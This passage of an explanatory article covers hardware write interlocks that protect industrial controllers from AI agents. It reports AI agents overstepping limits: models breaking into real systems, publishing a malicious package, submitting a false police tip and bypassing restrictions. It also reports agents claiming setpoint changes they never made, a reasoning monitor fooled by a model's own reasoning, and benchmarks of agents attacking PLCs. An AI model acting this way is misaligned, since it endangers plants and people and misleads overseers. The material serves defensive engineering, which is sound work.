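# Hardware write interlocks that keep AI agents out of running industrial controllers

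## How a controller's program is changed while a plant runs

A hardware write interlock physically prevents changes to an industrial controller's program, even if the surrounding software would allow them. It may be a key switch on the controller, a relay in the data line, or a permissive, which is a condition that must hold before an action can go ahead. These devices have a new use because AI agents (AI models that act through software tools over many steps) have started to work on the computers where engineers write and change controller programs. In a few installations, the agents send commands to the controllers themselves.

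### The controller, the safety controller and the engineering workstation

A controller, or PLC (programmable logic controller), is an industrial computer that drives equipment. In a repeating cycle called the scan, it reads inputs from sensors, runs its stored program on them, and sends outputs to valves and motors. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, control loops have cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The program is stored in memory that the user can rewrite, which makes a PLC easy to adapt but also lets anyone who can reach that memory change how the plant behaves.

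For example, liquid enters a tank in a chemical plant through an inlet valve and leaves at whatever rate the next stage draws it. A sensor measures the level, and the controller opens the valve when the reading is below a setpoint, or target, of 60 per cent and closes it when the reading is above. The program raises an alarm at 80 per cent. Operators monitor the process on a screen, where they can also change the setpoint.

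The tank also has an independent high-level trip to stop it overflowing if the controller fails with the valve open. A second sensor, at 90 per cent, feeds a safety controller whose only function is to shut a second valve upstream of the first. The sensor, safety controller and valve form a safety instrumented system (SIS), which brings a process to a safe state when it crosses a set limit. NIST says such systems are often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one does not harm the other. Engineers used to keep them off the control network, but some newer designs let the two systems communicate. This tank has the older arrangement, in which the two share nothing, so no write to the first controller can move the trip from 90 per cent.

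Both controllers get their programs from an engineering workstation, a computer that runs the controller maker's programming software. An engineer edits a project there, compiles it and sends the result to the controller. The controller runs its own copy of the program, so a change to the project does not affect the tank until someone transfers it.

### Six kinds of write

People can change a running controller in six main ways, listed here roughly in order of consequence, though one wrong number can do more harm than a careful firmware update.

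A value write changes a number that the program uses without changing the program itself. If someone raises the tank's setpoint to 75 per cent, the controller fills the tank to 75. If they raise it to 95, the controller keeps filling until the trip acts at 90. Operators make value writes as part of their ordinary work, so a plant can't block them all. The distinction between a value and a program also depends on how the programmer wrote the program. Changing the 80 per cent alarm limit takes a program write if the programmer typed it into the logic as a constant, but if the programmer made it a variable, any software with permission to write that variable can change it.

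A force overrides one input or output. *Force*, a help page from the large controller maker Rockwell Automation, explains that a forced input replaces the sensor's reading, whatever the sensor's real state, and a forced output replaces the result of the logic. If someone forces the tank's level input to 40 per cent, the controller's program still runs correctly, but it opens the inlet valve and holds it open. The operators' screen shows a steady 40, and the alarm at 80 never sounds. Only the trip still protects the tank, because it has its own sensor. Rockwell Automation's *Force I/O variables* also warns of sudden machine movement that could injure people.

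An online edit changes part of the program while the controller keeps running it. Rockwell Automation's *Edit a Safety Application* describes the steps for the company's controllers. The change begins as a pending edit, which exists only in the workstation's software. When the engineer accepts it, it becomes a test edit, and the controller runs the new logic while keeping the old version in memory. The engineer then either assembles the edit, which makes it part of the program, or cancels it. On the tank, one altered line could delete the alarm or stop the controller from closing the inlet valve when the level is above 60 per cent. The controller would keep running, and operators might notice nothing odd until the level rose. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, notes that intruders may prefer an online edit for this reason.

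A full download replaces the whole program and its configuration, and MITRE says it typically requires stopping the controller. While the controller is stopped, nothing regulates the tank, and the inlet valve's behavior depends on the resting state the designers set. A valve that springs shut will cut off the supply to the next stage of the plant, and one that holds its last position will let the level drift, perhaps far enough to cause a trip. Afterwards the controller runs the tank with whatever the new program contains.

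A controller's mode determines whether it runs its program and whether it accepts a new one. Many controllers have a mode selector, often a key switch, but MITRE's *Change Operating Mode* notes that software calls may also set the mode. Program mode allows downloads and often halts the logic, according to MITRE's *Detect Operating Mode*. If the logic halted, the tank would lose its level control at once, even though no code had changed. The mode change is listed above the download because a download often depends on it.

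The last kind of change is a firmware update. Firmware is the built-in software beneath the controller's program that runs the scan, handles network traffic and checks passwords. An update usually involves a restart, so the tank is again without level control for a while. More seriously, every check the controller makes on later writes then depends on the new firmware. A malicious version could show the operators a level of 60 per cent and an unaltered program while the tank filled. NIST includes firmware among the changes that control engineers should assess with security and IT staff.

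All six apply to the safety controller as well. As long as nobody writes to the safety controller and its trip works, the worst a write to the first controller can do to this tank's level is cause a trip or let the tank run dry. Either would interrupt production but wouldn't flood the site. A write that moved the trip point above the rim of the tank would remove the protection, and nobody would find out until the tank overfilled. Rockwell Automation therefore sets strict conditions for online edits of safety logic. The engineer must first unlock the safety program and remove its signature, a code that identifies the validated version. The plant must have some other protection in place during the work, and the engineer must revalidate every affected part before normal operation resumes. The company also advises making only minor changes this way.

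### Why plants don't stop first, and who may make the change

Stopping a controller also stops the process it controls. Many industrial processes are continuous, and NIST notes that outages often have to be planned days or weeks ahead. NIST also estimates that the equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and the plant changes in that time. The tank may get a larger pump or start to hold a different liquid. If every correction had to wait for the next shutdown, the plant could run for months on logic that its engineers knew was wrong.

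Controller makers therefore offer online editing as a normal feature. Rockwell Automation's *Online Edits* describes it as a way to modify a running system "without interrupting production", and tells engineers to validate and document their test edits before deployment. Plants are still far more cautious about changes than office IT departments. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* explains that changes are infrequent and often need extensive testing in an isolated environment first.

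The usual guards on such a change are software permissions, meaning limits that software enforces. MITRE's *Program Download* (2020) gives a fairly complete list. The controller should require a login and let only certain roles, such as engineers and field technicians, transfer a program or edit it online. An allow list can restrict connections to known workstations, network filters can block programming traffic from anywhere else, and the controller can check a digital signature on the program. With the first few of these in place, an operator's account could change the tank's setpoint but not its logic, while an engineer's account could change both, but only from one particular computer.

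Many installed systems lack encryption, error logging or even password protection, according to NIST, and their owners may have no way to add them. Even on better equipment, most permissions to change a program depend on who is connecting and from where, and very little on what the change would do to the plant. Attackers don't need special tools to make harmful changes. In what MITRE calls the 2026 Iranian Water Campaign, the group CyberAv3ngers used ordinary commercial programming software from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens to delete program logic and tamper with alarms.

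### Where an AI agent can sit

In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint guidance on AI in industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The risks it lists include process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. An agent's ability to cause such a bypass depends mostly on where it is connected in the plant.

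In an advisory role, the agent reads plant data and people act on what it tells them. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations* describes one such product from the German controller maker, which monitors process values and log files for deviations and gives service technicians a diagnosis with step-by-step instructions. An agent with only read access can make none of the six writes, but it might still wrongly conclude that the tank's level sensor has failed and advise a technician to force the input. The technician would at least have the chance to look at the tank first. A product's role can change, however. For a trade fair in April 2026, Beckhoff announced a demonstration in which CoAgent for Operations would control an industrial robot by voice command.

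AI assistants for the engineering workstation are now ordinary commercial products. On 28 April 2026, CODESYS, whose programming environment serves controllers from many makers, released an add-on that connects language models to it. According to CODESYS's *AI Meets IEC 61131-3*, the model can browse a project, write or replace code in one of the standard controller languages, run the compiler and correct the resulting errors. These edits take effect in the project immediately, and the software has limited means of undoing them, so the company strongly recommends version control. The tools work only on the project, not on the controller. The company plans to add online tools for monitoring and debugging, as well as agents that carry out many steps without a person confirming each one.

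Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent* writes controller code and configures drives, hardware and networks inside TIA Portal, the company's programming software. It became generally available on 20 April 2026, after a pilot with more than 100 customers, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026).

If an AI tool edits only the project, the program running in the controller doesn't change until an engineer downloads the result, so the protection is the engineer's review. Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* promises that engineers approve every AI-generated result before it is applied. This review is useful, but it probably protects less than it seems to. CODESYS, which has reason to be optimistic, warns that AI-generated changes are regularly too complex to validate reliably by human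 review alone, and treats high test coverage as a prerequisite.

*Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, a trade commentary in Manufacturing Business Technology, points out that a general-purpose agent that can operate the whole computer works within the logged-in user's session and so has that user's access, even where the plant never approved an AI rollout. On an engineering workstation, such an agent could make any write the engineer can, including firmware if the engineer's tools can load it. If the same workstation serves the safety controller, the agent could also change the safety trip.

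The remaining place is a live connection to the controller, which researchers have tried on real machines. Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, gave language models three tools to read, write or adjust variables on a Siemens controller through OPC UA, a standard for industrial data exchange. Each of five models received 50 commands covering up to four parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5 models carried out 96 to 98 per cent correctly and two open-weight models 90 per cent, though newer models would presumably do better. Nine of the errors came mostly from a missing minus sign. When told to reduce a motor's speed by 10, for example, GPT-5 raised it by 10. The researchers then moved the system to a working spray-coating machine, where one of the variables accepts the names of actions. When the model writes "Apply Coating" to that variable, the robot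 starts to spray, even though the command is formally a value write, the mildest kind on the list.

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a more guarded arrangement, in which agents changed setpoints on an air-drying plant that several research groups use daily. Every command went through a single piece of code that checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had written to the plant recently, and whether the change was too large or came too soon after the last. The agents brought the plant to its target in 12 of 14 runs. The code refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen of those refusals were for setpoints the run did not allow, but the researchers had deliberately not told the agents which one was allowed.

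In at least four runs, the agents also reported setpoint changes they had never made. In one of these, an agent sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes. An operator who wants to know what an agent has done to a plant therefore needs a record from the write path itself. This system kept such a record.

An arrangement like Joo and Kim's might let an agent move the tank's setpoint between 50 and 70 per cent and do nothing else. An agent connected through the maker's programming protocol could also attempt online edits and downloads, subject to any permissions the controller enforced. The checking code is also a software permission, and it protects the plant only if the agent has no other route to the controller.

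## Why software permissions may not stop an AI agent

The case for a barrier outside the software rests on three premises: an agent acts with the rights of the session it runs in, a software permission is a setting that software can misapply or change, and capable agents sometimes work around their restrictions. If all three are true, some unwanted writes will get past the permissions, and a barrier that doesn't depend on software should stop some of them. The evidence for these premises varies widely in quality, and most of it comes from laboratories and computer networks, not working plants.

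### An agent has the rights of its session

Controllers usually can't tell whether a person or an AI agent is using a connection, so an agent can generally do whatever its session allows. On some controllers, a network connection alone allows a great deal.

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured what agents could achieve with only such a connection. They linked four commercial controllers running real programs, from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulations of four processes: a single tank, a heater, a vessel in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four connected tanks. Each agent got the controller's network address, a short description of the process, a limited view of its readings and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank's level above 85 per cent for 30 seconds. It had to work out which protocol the controller used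 and which variables mattered, within 100 actions and one hour.

Five models each tried all 16 pairings of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. The agents reached the goal in 75 of them, or 31 per cent. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 accounted for about half of those successes.

| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | Pairings with at least one success (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 |
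| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 |

In 98 of the failed runs, the agent never got a valid reading. Nearly all of these were on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers, where only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever got through. In another 62, the agent changed a variable that the process used but couldn't hold the dangerous state long enough, often because the control program kept correcting it or because the goal needed two conditions at once. In the other five, the agent got a valid reading but never changed a variable that the process used.

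An unfamiliar protocol seems to be weak protection. When the researchers replaced the four controllers with a software controller that used a single common protocol, the agents changed a relevant variable in all 60 runs and reached the goal in 30. On the Siemens and Schneider controllers, fuller readings from the process raised the agents' success rate after a relevant write from 44 to 64 per cent.

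In 141 of the 142 runs where an agent read valid data, it went on to make a write that the controller accepted. But Zhou and colleagues had deliberately left the controllers writable, so the runs did not test whether an agent could get past permissions. They also did not test how inclined agents are to make such writes, since the instructions described an authorised test and told the agents not to give up early.

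In the plants that NIST describes, where controllers may lack even a password, it is realistic to assume that an agent starts with an open connection. Elsewhere, the owner can give the agent a more limited session, perhaps one that can only read. The assumption of an open connection is therefore mainly a reason to limit sessions, and it supports hardware interlocks only if limited sessions later gain more access.

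### Permissions can fail without anyone noticing

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. None involved a plant controller. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine and was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

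One of the incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August, because an earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A problem in a plant could easily go unnoticed too. If an engineer mistakenly adds the agent's computer to a controller's allow list, nothing stops working and no alarm sounds, so nobody has a reason to look.

A permission can also fail because the code that enforces it has a flaw. In 2026, the security company Forescout tested whether Claude could help exploit such a flaw in a WAGO 750-831 controller. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the controller over the network run their own code on it without logging in, so the controller's passwords and roles don't stop them. The researchers already had a working attack on a similar WAGO model. To adapt it, they gave Claude analysis tools and a connection to a live controller.

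The attack eventually worked, but the researchers did much of the thinking. They steered Claude away from dead ends, supplied missing context and switched to a stronger model. The final stage took eight and a half hours and cost about $536 in usage fees. Daniel dos Santos, who heads the research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "did not manage to construct the exploit entirely autonomously". Forescout concedes that the same researcher could probably have done the job faster and more cheaply alone. Once Claude could run code on the controller, though, it produced two working variants in only 12 minutes.

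The researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack into a program for controlling the device remotely. One trial version wrote to memory that turned out to be permanent storage, and the controller never worked again. Nobody had intended that write, and it didn't pass through the programming software or any login. Forescout concludes that "an authorized agent taking the wrong action on a physical system" is a more immediate danger than an agent that decides to attack.

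The experiment is good evidence that a controller's permissions can't be relied on if its firmware is flawed, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do on its own, because people chose the target, supplied the flaw and asked for the attack.

### Agents sometimes work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), the company's first account, covered three of the four break-ins. Anthropic then regarded them as closer to operational failures. The models had often described the internet as part of a simulation, and the company took those descriptions at face value. By September it had changed its mind and identified two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its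 task even when that could cause harm.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Anthropic later re-ran the episode from intermediate points with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

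The case of Claude Opus 4.7 is less dramatic but probably more relevant to a plant. The model correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network and the name matched the fictional target's. A plant network may hold dozens of controllers with similar names, and an agent that treats whatever it can reach as permitted could write to the wrong one without hostile intent. Clear instructions seem to help, since Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

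In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

These numbers probably don't carry over to a plant, because the testers told the models to attack something and ran them without the safeguards that protect released models. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide anything or pursued a goal beyond the assigned task, and it considers what they did unlikely in ordinary use. But the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the models' actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which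 Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions on real websites, some during tasks unrelated to hacking. Again, no plant controller was involved. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police tip form for an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, and on 18 July the model submitted a made-up tip.

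The Claude model that sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip wasn't really working around a restriction. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but nobody had thought to prohibit forms. The same report describes clearer cases, in which Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that sites offered only for a fee. Instead of relying on better instructions, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

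Monitoring can also fail, because a monitor that takes an agent's explanations into account can repeat the agent's mistakes. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, would reliably have caught the behaviour in the September assessment. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

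The evidence therefore shows only that some capable models sometimes bypass a restriction that blocks a task. No source here documents an agent doing this at a working plant, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often it would happen there.

### What good software enforcement can do

An owner who wants to rely on software doesn't have to give the agent an engineer's login and hope for the best. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, describe a much tighter arrangement on a sputtering machine, which builds up very thin layers of material in a vacuum chamber. The agent wrote recipes for a mirror of 30 paired layers of ruthenium and carbon, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. It could reach the machine only through 17 tools, and the server that controls the machine enforced the limits on them in five ways:

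- The agent server doesn't start without a particular licence feature.
- The agent needs a key, which carries one of three levels of access: reading the machine's state, writing and running recipes, or commanding devices directly.
- Limits for the whole installation can lower the level of any key.
- The server checks each command against the key's level before it reaches the hardware.
- The code that drives the hardware applies the same interlocks to the agent as to operators at their panels.

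The agent had a recipe key, which didn't let it command devices directly. Penkov and colleagues report no case in which it exceeded that level of access. Once, when the machine was in local mode, the server refused three uploads. The agent kept checking for remote mode instead of stopping as its instructions required, but none of the uploads went through. The work also went well. The first two mirrors missed the target thickness by about 20 per cent, but after two rounds of measurement and correction the agent came within 0.8 per cent of it.

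Penkov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody deliberately tried to break the system. They contrast it with a system for controlling trapped ions, whose developers ran 1,932 attack scripts against their own safety filter and found that part of it could be evaded. The paper also discloses that Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, and that 16 defects were found during the work.

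Some of the faults arose because the software's information about the machine was wrong. Every configuration file had the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves swapped, so a recipe could pass the safety checks and still open the wrong valve. Penkov found the error while preparing new instructions and corrected it before the agent used the real chamber. In one run, a power supply's reading was out of date, so the agent couldn't see that the supply was delivering no voltage. In another, a complete recipe ran with nothing in the holder. A key switch wouldn't have prevented any of these faults, because the agent had permission to do what it was doing.

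A validator addresses part of this problem by checking what a proposed action would do. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, set out a design for recovering from plant faults in which the language model "never holds execution authority". The agent proposes an action *a*, and a separate validator calculates

*z* = *V*(*x*, *a*, *K*, *M*)

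from the plant's current state *x*, the proposed action, a store of knowledge about the plant *K* and a model *M* of how the plant responds. The system carries out the action only if *z* is "accept". Otherwise it returns the reason for the refusal to the agent, which can try again until it has used up a fixed budget of attempts. After that, a fallback that engineers designed in advance takes over. Ordinary controllers run the fast control loops throughout.

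The validator can be symbolic or based on simulation. For the tank in the previous section, a symbolic validator might check that the setpoint exists and that the new value is within its permitted range. This is quick and gives the same answer every time, but it would accept a setpoint of 85 per cent if the range allowed it. A simulation could predict that, with a larger pump, the level would overshoot to 90 per cent and cause a trip. This takes longer, and its accuracy depends on the model of the tank.

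The best argument for software enforcement is that a validator can accept one setpoint and refuse another, whereas a physical switch can't distinguish a corrected alarm from a deleted one. It is less clear how well validators work in practice. Vyas and colleagues provide two simulated plants for testing such designs but report no performance figures. They also warn that someone could hide instructions for the model in the plant text it reads. The validator would still check the resulting proposals, but it could stop only those that broke a rule or failed in its simulation.

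### What a barrier outside the software adds

An agent with another route to the controller can bypass both designs, as it can Joo and Kim's checking code. The owner can close that route with network rules, but those are settings too.

A physical barrier can help because it fails for different reasons than software permissions do. A mistaken allow list, a flaw in a login routine or a monitor that accepts a bad explanation won't turn a key or close a relay. People can still leave a key in the wrong position, just as they can leave a setting wrong. The benefit depends on how often both kinds of barrier fail together, and on whether the switch itself blocks the write or the controller's firmware only reads the switch's position. In the WAGO experiment, the attacker's code ran inside the controller, so a switch that the firmware only reads might have made no difference.

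The rules of *PLCBench* prohibited changes to the controllers' programs, so the agents achieved all 75 of their successes with value writes. An interlock that blocked only program writes would have stopped none of them. In the single-tank process, the controller's own protective logic drained the tank at 90 per cent, but the agents still held the level above 85 per cent in 25 of the 34 runs in which they changed a relevant variable. Zhou and colleagues recommend limiting which values a session may change and, where the consequences justify it, adding safety mechanisms that don't depend on variables in the same writable controller.

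## What makes a write interlock a hardware interlock

Two write interlocks can have identical keys on the front panel and work quite differently inside.

In an interrupting interlock, the key physically breaks the path that the write must travel, so the blocking doesn't depend on software or firmware. In a position-reading interlock, the key only changes a signal, which the controller's firmware reads to accept or refuse the write. A software permission has no physical part.

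The way to tell them apart is to ask whether the barrier would still block the write if someone replaced all the software and firmware on both sides of it, in the workstation, the controller and anything between them. An interrupting interlock would, but a position-reading interlock or a software permission wouldn't, because the new code could leave out the check. This test is deliberately extreme, but it avoids having to guess which flaw an attacker or an AI agent might find.

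The lock tab on an SD memory card is a familiar position-reading switch. According to SanDisk, the card's circuitry has no information about the tab's position. A switch in the socket passes the position to the host, such as a camera or a computer, which is responsible for protecting the card. Microchip's *SDHCx_IsWriteProtected Function* describes a function for one family of chips that returns "true" if the card is write-protected and "false" if it isn't. A program that never called the function could write to a locked card.

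### The definition in US nuclear guidance

The clearest definition of a hardware interlock comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A reactor has several safety divisions, separate sets of equipment that perform the same protective functions, so that a fault in one doesn't remove the protection. As plants moved to digital networks, the NRC needed rules for communication between the divisions and with outside equipment. *Design Practices for Communications and Workstations in Highly Integrated Control Rooms* (Kisner, Holcomb and colleagues, 2009), the research behind those rules, found that existing standards lacked the detail needed to judge whether such communication left the divisions independent.

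The NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (2009), usually cited as DI&C-ISG-04, Revision 1, deals with program changes in section 1, point 10. While a safety division is operating, its software should be protected from alteration "by hardwired interlocks or by physical disconnection of maintenance and monitoring equipment". Point 10 also requires a physical restriction that keeps a workstation from making changes in more than one division at a time. It accepts three means:

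- a physical disconnection of the cable;
- a keylock switch that "physically opens the data transmission circuit";
- a keylock switch that interrupts the connection through hardwired logic, which the NRC defines as circuitry that physically interrupts the flow of information.

The NRC adds that "provisions that rely on software to effect the disconnection are not acceptable." US nuclear engineers have argued over how this applies to a key switch that software reads. Strictly, the list of three is part of the restriction on changing several divisions at once, but point 10 contains no other explanation of "hardwired."

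If the tank from the earlier sections had two independent trips, each with its own sensor, safety controller and valve, this restriction would let the workstation reach only one of them at a time. A bad change could disable that trip and leave the other working. Someone would have to move the cable or turn the key before the workstation could reach the second trip.

Point 10 allows software to record whether the circuit is open and to handle the effects of the opening, for instance by showing the workstation as disconnected instead of reporting a fault. A workstation may also change setpoints and other values in a safety function, either while the affected channel is out of service or through two processors that share memory. One processor handles communication and writes incoming data to fixed locations in the shared memory. The other runs the safety function and reads the data from those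 locations. This second processor accepts no interrupts from outside its division, and under point 11 no message should be able to make it jump to a different part of its program.

On the tank, a message sent by this route could change the trip level but not the program. The arrangement doesn't ensure that the new level is sensible.

The 2009 guidance was never binding like a regulation, and an applicant could propose another method. It is also no longer current as a separate document. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls* lists it as closed, with its content incorporated into Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.152 in July 2023. The February 2023 draft of that revision, the NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), keeps a version of point 11 but limits it to instructions that could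 harm the processor's functioning. The draft relies on an engineering standard, IEEE 7-4.3.2-2016, for much of the rest and doesn't repeat the wording on hardwired logic. The 2009 text is still the best source for an explicit statement of the distinction.

### The AND gate

The NRC's example of hardwired logic is an electronic AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The key switch sets one input, *S*, and the data line from the workstation supplies the other, *D*. The output, *Y*, goes to the controller.

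| Key switch (*S*) | Data line (*D*) | Output to the controller (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (locked) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (locked) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (unlocked) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (unlocked) | 1 | 1 |

When the key is unlocked, *Y* equals *D*, so the data passes through unchanged. When the key is locked, *Y* is 0 whatever *D* is. The controller then receives 00000 whether the workstation sends 10110, 01001 or nothing at all, so no information gets through.

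An agent in full control of the workstation controls only *D*. Replacing the controller's firmware doesn't help the agent either, because new firmware could interpret *Y* differently, but a constant zero contains no message. On many serial links a constant zero looks like a broken wire, an effect that software may accommodate under point 10.

Now suppose the designer connects the same key switch to an ordinary input on the controller. The firmware reads the input and stores it as a number, *K*, which is 0 for locked and 1 for unlocked. When a program write arrives, the firmware carries it out only if *K* is 1. As long as the firmware works as designed, the truth table is the same as before, with *K* in place of *S*.

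Unlike a hardware interlock, a firmware check takes place after the write has reached the controller. An attacker could change the stored value of *K* or remove the comparison. They could also exploit a flaw in the code that receives messages to take control before the firmware checks *K*. Forescout's attack on the WAGO controller used roughly this kind of flaw.

An ordinary test can't distinguish the two designs because their truth tables are the same. An engineer who locks the key, attempts a download and sees it fail learns that the interlock works in normal conditions, but not what blocked the download. The maker's description may not identify the mechanism either. Rockwell Automation's *Requirements for System Integrity* states that nobody can update the controller's firmware while its mode switch is in the RUN position, which would be true of either design. To find out which design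 a controller uses, someone has to trace the circuit or get the maker to explain it.

A gate in hardwired logic can also fail in a way that lets data through while the key is locked. But Lundteigen (2026) points out in *Hardware and Software Logic* that hardwired functions are typically simple enough to verify and fail in well-understood ways. However, they take more work to change than software, and the wiring quickly becomes complicated as functions are added.

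### Harder cases

A designer may build the AND gate inside a programmable chip, whose internal connections depend on a configuration held in memory. The result behaves like a gate, but anyone who can load a new configuration can remove it. For priority modules, which choose between competing commands to a valve or pump, the NRC treats the contents of such memory as software and asks for designs in which nobody can alter the programmable logic while it is installed in the module. It also asks that some memory be changeable only by replacing the chip. A gate in a programmable chip is therefore an interrupting interlock only if no write can reach its configuration.

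Write-protect jumpers are also hard to classify. A jumper is a small removable connector that joins two pins on a circuit board. In some devices the firmware checks the jumper and refuses changes if it is in the protected position, which makes it a position-reading interlock. In others the jumper sits in the line that carries the write signal to a memory chip. Without that signal the chip can't store anything new, whatever code the processor runs, so a jumper that breaks the line is an interrupting interlock.

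Even then, the jumper protects only that chip. Many controllers copy their program into working memory when they start and run it from there. Malicious code could alter that copy, and the tank would run on the altered logic until a restart brought back the original. Some chips have a write-protect pin that takes effect only after software sets a particular bit, so a jumper on such a pin still depends on software.

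A managed network switch (a device that joins network cables and that administrators can configure remotely) can disable the port leading to a controller, but this is a software permission because firmware keeps the port closed. An administrator's password or a flaw in the device could open it again without anyone visiting the plant, even though the disabled port looks just like an unplugged cable from the workstation.

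An unplugged cable easily passes the test if writes have no other route to the controller. But the controller may have a second network port, a wireless module or a link to a neighbouring controller, and replacement firmware could turn on a connection that the original kept off. The test therefore has to cover every physical route, including those not in use.

A key that only raises an alarm isn't an interlock, because the write still goes through. Relays, which are switches worked by an electromagnet, illustrate the difference. According to Lundteigen, a relay may have primary contacts, which do the switching, and auxiliary contacts, which report status or raise an alarm. In one of Lundteigen's examples, excessive pressure or level makes a relay release. One contact then breaks a circuit to start a shutdown, while another turns on an alarm on the operators' screen. If an engineer wired up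 only the alarm contact, the relay would release and the alarm would appear, but the process would keep running.

An alarm on a write key can still be useful, especially alongside a contact that blocks the write. In relays for safety applications, the contacts are mechanically linked and can't move independently, so software can read one contact to log whether the other is open. A fault in the logging software won't close the data line. Point 10 permits this kind of status logging.

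### What a position-reading switch still provides

A position-reading interlock fails if someone replaces or subverts the firmware, but many unwanted writes don't involve firmware tampering. An agent may have an engineer's password, or the wrong computer may be on the allow list. If the firmware is sound and the key is locked, the controller refuses the write in both cases. No network message can turn the key, so someone has to turn it in person. Yokogawa's *Hardware Protection* describes a write-protect switch inside the company's pressure transmitters. A technician must disconnect the power and remove a cover to reach it. That is a considerable obstacle to an agent at a workstation, regardless of how the electronics use the switch.

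Tinnel and Cochrane, in *Getting to the HART of the Matter*, report some of the few direct tests of such protection. Working with an oil and gas industry consortium, they tested nine safety instruments, including pressure and temperature transmitters, gas detectors and valve positioners. Their simulated attacker had taken over the computer that manages the instruments and tried to change their settings. On the tank, such a change could make the independent level sensor read low, so the trip would never act even though nobody had touched the safety controller.

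Three of the instruments had write-protect jumpers or switches, and the testers bypassed none of them, although they didn't block a few maintenance commands. Six had protection that relied wholly or partly on software, and the testers bypassed all six. The passcodes had only four or eight characters, and the instruments allowed unlimited guesses. The passcodes also crossed the network in readable form unless someone had turned on the optional encryption.

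The testers also tried blocking write commands at the safety controller that connected the management computer to the instruments. This was the next best protection, but they bypassed it completely in one of the four systems. Three of the systems could block commands specific to one type of device, but doing so also stopped status readings from reaching the operators.

*Project 12 Safety Instrumentation Final Report* (Tinnel and Lindqvist, 2021) calls hardware write protection "the only fully protective means" of preventing unauthorised changes to the instruments. The evidence doesn't quite support "fully". The sample was small and limited to vendors who agreed to take part. More importantly, the simulated attacker could not tamper with the vendors' firmware, so a jumper that firmware merely reads could have done as well as one that interrupts a line. The tests are good evidence that a physical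 switch protects better than a passcode against someone sending commands, but they can't show how much more protection an interrupting interlock gives than a position-reading one.

Either kind requires a person to move the switch but not to make each write, so an agent with remote access can make changes for as long as the switch stays unlocked.

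## Key-operated mode selectors and what each position allows

Mode selectors often have three or four positions. Each position allows a different set of writes, and the same label can mean different things on controllers from different manufacturers.

The Tricon is a safety controller from Schneider Electric's Triconex brand. Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers mostly run ordinary processes. In the tank example, a Logix controller could hold the level at 60 per cent while a Tricon ran the independent trip at 90 per cent.

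### The Tricon's four positions

Engineers program a Tricon with TriStation 1131 software. Invensys' *Tricon V10 Conformance to Regulatory Guide 1.152* (2010) describes what the key allows TriStation and other outside computers to do.

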